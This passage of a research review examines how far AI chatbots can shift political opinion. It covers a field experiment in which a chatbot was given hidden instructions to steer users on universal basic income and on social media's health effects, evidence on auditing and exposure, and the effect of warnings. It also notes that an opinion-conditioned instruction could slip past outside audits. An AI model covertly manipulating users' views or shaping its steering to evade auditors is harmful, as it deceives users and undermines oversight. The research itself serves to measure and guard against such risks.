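The measured effect was about a fifth of that. Dividing it by the share of people reached gives the effect per person reached, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068 SD. Rare exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the gap, leaving a factor of about five due to something else.

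One possible explanation is the length of the message. In a typical stealth conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, against 212 in the overt chat. The stealth participants who saw any argument for the intended side had fewer than three such conversations on average, so they may have read less about UBI in eight weeks than the overt group read in one sitting. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of AI and expert persuaders traced the AI's advantage to how much information it delivers and how quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot limited to two sentences in a conversation about something else loses most of that advantage.

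The effect may also have faded, since the final survey could come weeks after someone read an argument, whereas the overt group answered straight after the chat. Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24% of respondents who had an opening for UBI within a day of the survey. For them, the effect on each person reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the figure for the whole sample. Taken at face value, this means fading accounts for a factor of two and the weaker message for the remaining factor of two and a half. But nobody assigned these people a late opening, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, so the split is little more than a guess.

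The tenfold figure also compares a lasting stealth effect with a fresh overt one. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect survived, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. In an earlier experiment on immigration, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If the overt effect on UBI had faded at the same rate, about 0.2 SD would have remained, which is still six times the stealth effect.

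Velez and colleagues also argue that more exposure did not produce more persuasion. The third of participants whose habits offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, yet the effect was no larger in the top third. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even if every conversation had moved opinion equally, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the study was too small to detect that difference.

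### Replaying old conversations

The researchers developed the hidden instruction without influencing anyone. They gave the chatbot a draft instruction and the opening messages that participants had sent before the treatment began, then counted how often its new replies, which no participant saw, raised UBI. With the first draft, the chatbot raised UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when it was meant to support it, but in only 2 of 40 when it was meant to oppose it. An automated tool then revised the wording to make the two versions more even and more natural. On 100 new messages, the chatbot raised UBI 30% of the time with the final supportive version and 23% with the opposing one.

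In live use, the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, so the replay had overestimated exposure roughly eightfold. The tasks in the first four weeks may partly explain the gap, because some of them asked participants to research economic data or check political claims, and participants talked about other things when they chose their own topics. Replay works well for testing how a chatbot responds to a given message, but it can't show how often people will send such messages without assigned tasks.

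The researchers also used replay to rank participants by how many openings they were likely to offer, and the comparison of thirds uses that ranking. They then used replay to explore what would have happened if the stealth chatbot had been blunter. They took 437 opening messages that had led it to mention UBI and generated replies to the same messages under the overt instruction. A model that predicts which replies users will like scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs. No human readers compared the replies, so this is only weak evidence that blunt persuasion annoys people.

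### Three protections and their price

Everyone in the experiment had agreed to take part. The consent form gave the length of the study and the pay, and warned that participants might encounter persuasive information, but it did not name UBI or say that the chatbot would have a hidden goal. Participants were told much more than the members of r/changemyview were, though this was still far from full disclosure. Because the study sought consent, some participants may have been on their guard, and those who enrolled were an unusual group, fewer than one in a thousand of those invited. Among those randomised, 51.5% were Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states.

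The platform was private, so no bystander could read the arguments, and automatic alerts let the researchers respond to unsafe conversations. But people may trust an assistant they have relied on for years more than a platform they have known for a month, so the test may understate persuasion in ordinary use. The payments have the opposite effect, because someone who must hold ten conversations a week to earn $4 will probably give a chatbot more chances to persuade them than usual.

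Choosing UBI as the issue protected elections because it gets little attention from elected officials. The treatment also ended five weeks before the November midterms, and the sample was far too small to put a statewide contest at risk. The chatbot argued on both sides. It opposed UBI with 903 people and supported it with 519, because more participants had started out in favour. But the result provides little direct evidence about persuasion on candidates or partisan issues, where Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects because people hold firmer views.

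These protections cover outsiders better than participants. Velez and colleagues do not report a debriefing. In a July pilot, they had also randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two versions of the chatbot. When social media came up, one version was instructed to argue that it benefits mental health and to leave out the harms, while the other was instructed to give a balanced account. Eight weeks later, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. An effect that small is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it concerns health, and a specific correction would have been easy to send.

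### Could a determined company do more?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that regulators and customers would then notice. They cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them.

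They also list ways a company could go further than they did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, and deliberately kept those restrained. A company could train the model itself to persuade, steer its web searches towards favourable sources, and run the campaign for years on people who trust the product.

Their own pilot partly supports this reply. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and the hidden one-sided instruction moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. That is five times the UBI effect and about half the effect of the overt conversation. The subject and comparison group were different, so the effects aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the UBI instruction was weak because participants rarely discussed UBI, not because the instruction was hidden. A company that wanted to influence something users ask about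 every day, such as which product to buy, would not have that problem.

The commercial penalty also looks mild. People in the stealth group were 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But their trust in it did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. They were paid to use it, so the message count is a poor guide to what customers would do, but the evidence for a consumer backlash is mostly what people said they would do.

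Outside audits are the better safeguard. An auditor can send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers start to favor one side. This works well against a change that applies to all users, but it would work less well against an instruction like the one in this experiment. That instruction depended on each person's existing opinion, so an auditor with a new account might never trigger it.

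Even a small effect could matter if it reached enough people, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million voters who use the same chatbot is 100,000 votes. The experiment can't confirm that such a shift would occur, because its estimate for the imaginary ballot measure is also compatible with no shift.

### What it costs to start a conversation

A political campaign doesn't own a chatbot that millions of people already use, so it has to find an audience before it can persuade anyone. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, follows Zaller in treating persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, but the paper also estimates the cost of getting voters to receive the message.

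They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Running the model added 5 cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68 each. In their survey experiment on immigration, a conversation still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later, so winning one extra supporter would take 20 conversations and cost about $74. They repeated the exercise with a $1 reward for chatting, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. For comparison, they estimated the cost of showing people a persuasive video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement.

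| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person | Assumed effect | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no reward | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot comes out cheaper only because of the effects the researchers assumed. In the survey experiment, the video was about as persuasive as the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would remain in a real advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest figure, 1%, for the video but left the chatbot's effect at its full survey size. With the median answer, the video would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per supporter, a tenth of the price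 of the unpaid chatbot conversations. The researchers say they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, since the people who chatted through Meta seemed less engaged than those on Prolific.

Their point about scale doesn't depend on this choice. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. At that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, even if the chatbot's effect stayed the same. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. These figures date from early 2025, and more people use chatbots now, but a campaign would still have to get them to talk to its own chatbot.

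### What people actually ask chatbots

Researchers can also analyse records of past conversations, which lets them study exposure without influencing anyone. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) covered 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Zu used two language models to classify users' messages by whether they were political, what they were about and what the user wanted. Politics came up in 3.9% of conversations, under a definition broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency. Most of these users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion.

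AI companies have larger records of conversations and can study them without publishing anyone's messages. Anthropic describes a system in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each. Anthropic says that in 2026 it let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, use the system on about 250,000 conversations. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, so the research is not yet fully independent.

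Anthropic published two reports on the US midterms, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May.

| Records | Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Zu, 2023 to 2025 | Politics and government, broadly | 3.9% |
| Free Systems, April and May 2026 | Politics and public record | About 0.5% |
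| Anthropic, late September 2026 | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, late September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, late September 2026 | Whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
| Anthropic, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly | About 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

Much of the variation comes from definitions. Each conversation's subject is also a language model's judgement. The people in these records don't represent all voters. Zu's largest collection, for example, comes from free services whose users agreed to have their conversations released.

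A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about elections. The chance that at least one of the 80 is about elections is 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about 34%. In practice the figure will be lower, because some people raise politics often and others never do. In the field experiment, for example, people in the stealth group averaged 65 conversations each, and UBI was mentioned in 3.4% of them. If those mentions had been spread randomly across the group's conversations, about 89% of the group would have had at least one, but only 60% did.

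Timing matters at least as much. A test in a quiet month protects the election but misses the days when people are most likely to talk to a chatbot about politics. Conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common on Election Day as in late September, when the field experiment ended. On the experimental platform, only 0.74% of conversations during the treatment concerned the midterms. Zu also found that after news organisations called the 2024 presidential election, American users became more likely to express opinions, and did so in more emotional and extreme terms, while users elsewhere did not.

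The average also hides differences between contests. Most people asked Claude for facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In judicial races and on ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Few voters have settled opinions in these contests, so opportunities to persuade may be most common where persuasion works best.

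A request for information can also lead to harm. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation. But in earlier experiments, facts were among the most persuasive things a chatbot could offer, and a biased chatbot could choose which ones to give. Researchers can see from logs that people asked about a ballot measure, but they need a control group or a later survey to tell whether the answer changed a vote.

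Multiplying exposure from logs by the effect from a survey experiment can overstate persuasion. For UBI, it would have predicted 0.18 SD, five times too much. The effect has to be measured with messages like those people would really encounter, at the same length and in the same setting.

### Do warnings and consent weaken the result?

Ordinary users also differ from participants in that nobody has just told them a chatbot may try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested the effect of such a message in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued against each person's view on housing or on one of 15 other political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present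 only one side.

The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found a smaller reduction with a more partisan message. They had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this message reduced the correction's persuasive effect by 28%. People who read that version stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

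A test that gives participants a pointed warning could therefore measure about half the effect the chatbot would have on unwarned people. If the unwarned effect is 8 points, the test would measure about 4, and a safety team with a limit of 5 would pass a model it should have stopped. This error understates the risk, unlike the error from forced exposure.

However, it would be wrong to double the results of every study with a consent form. Everyone in both experiments had agreed to take part, including those who saw no warning, so the 48% is the effect of adding a prominent warning to ordinary consent. Neither experiment measured the effect of ordinary consent itself. A line about "persuasive information" in a form read weeks earlier probably has a much weaker effect than a message on the screen just before the conversation.

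Consent is also unlikely to explain the field experiment's small effect. Even if it had halved the hidden instruction's influence, the effect without consent would have been only about 0.07 SD. The overt group had signed the same form and still moved by 0.36 SD, even though they recognised the persuasion. They rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them.

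Protected tests should distort comparisons between chatbots less than estimates of how persuasive each one is. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the warning worked better on some topics than on others, or better against emotional appeals than factual ones, though each separate estimate was imprecise. The ranking might still change for deceptive chatbots, since alert participants may catch clumsy lies but miss subtle ones.

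Researchers who need an unwarned result can get one honestly by asking people beforehand whether they are willing to join studies that withhold some information, as Salvi and colleagues did for their bookshop study, and explaining everything at the end. They could also measure the effect of consent directly by randomly giving participants either a general consent form or one that states the chatbot's goal, then randomly assigning half of each group to a persuasive chatbot and half to a neutral one. If the specific form halved an effect of 0.36 SD, a study of about 3,900 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study could use an invented issue to avoid influencing a real vote.
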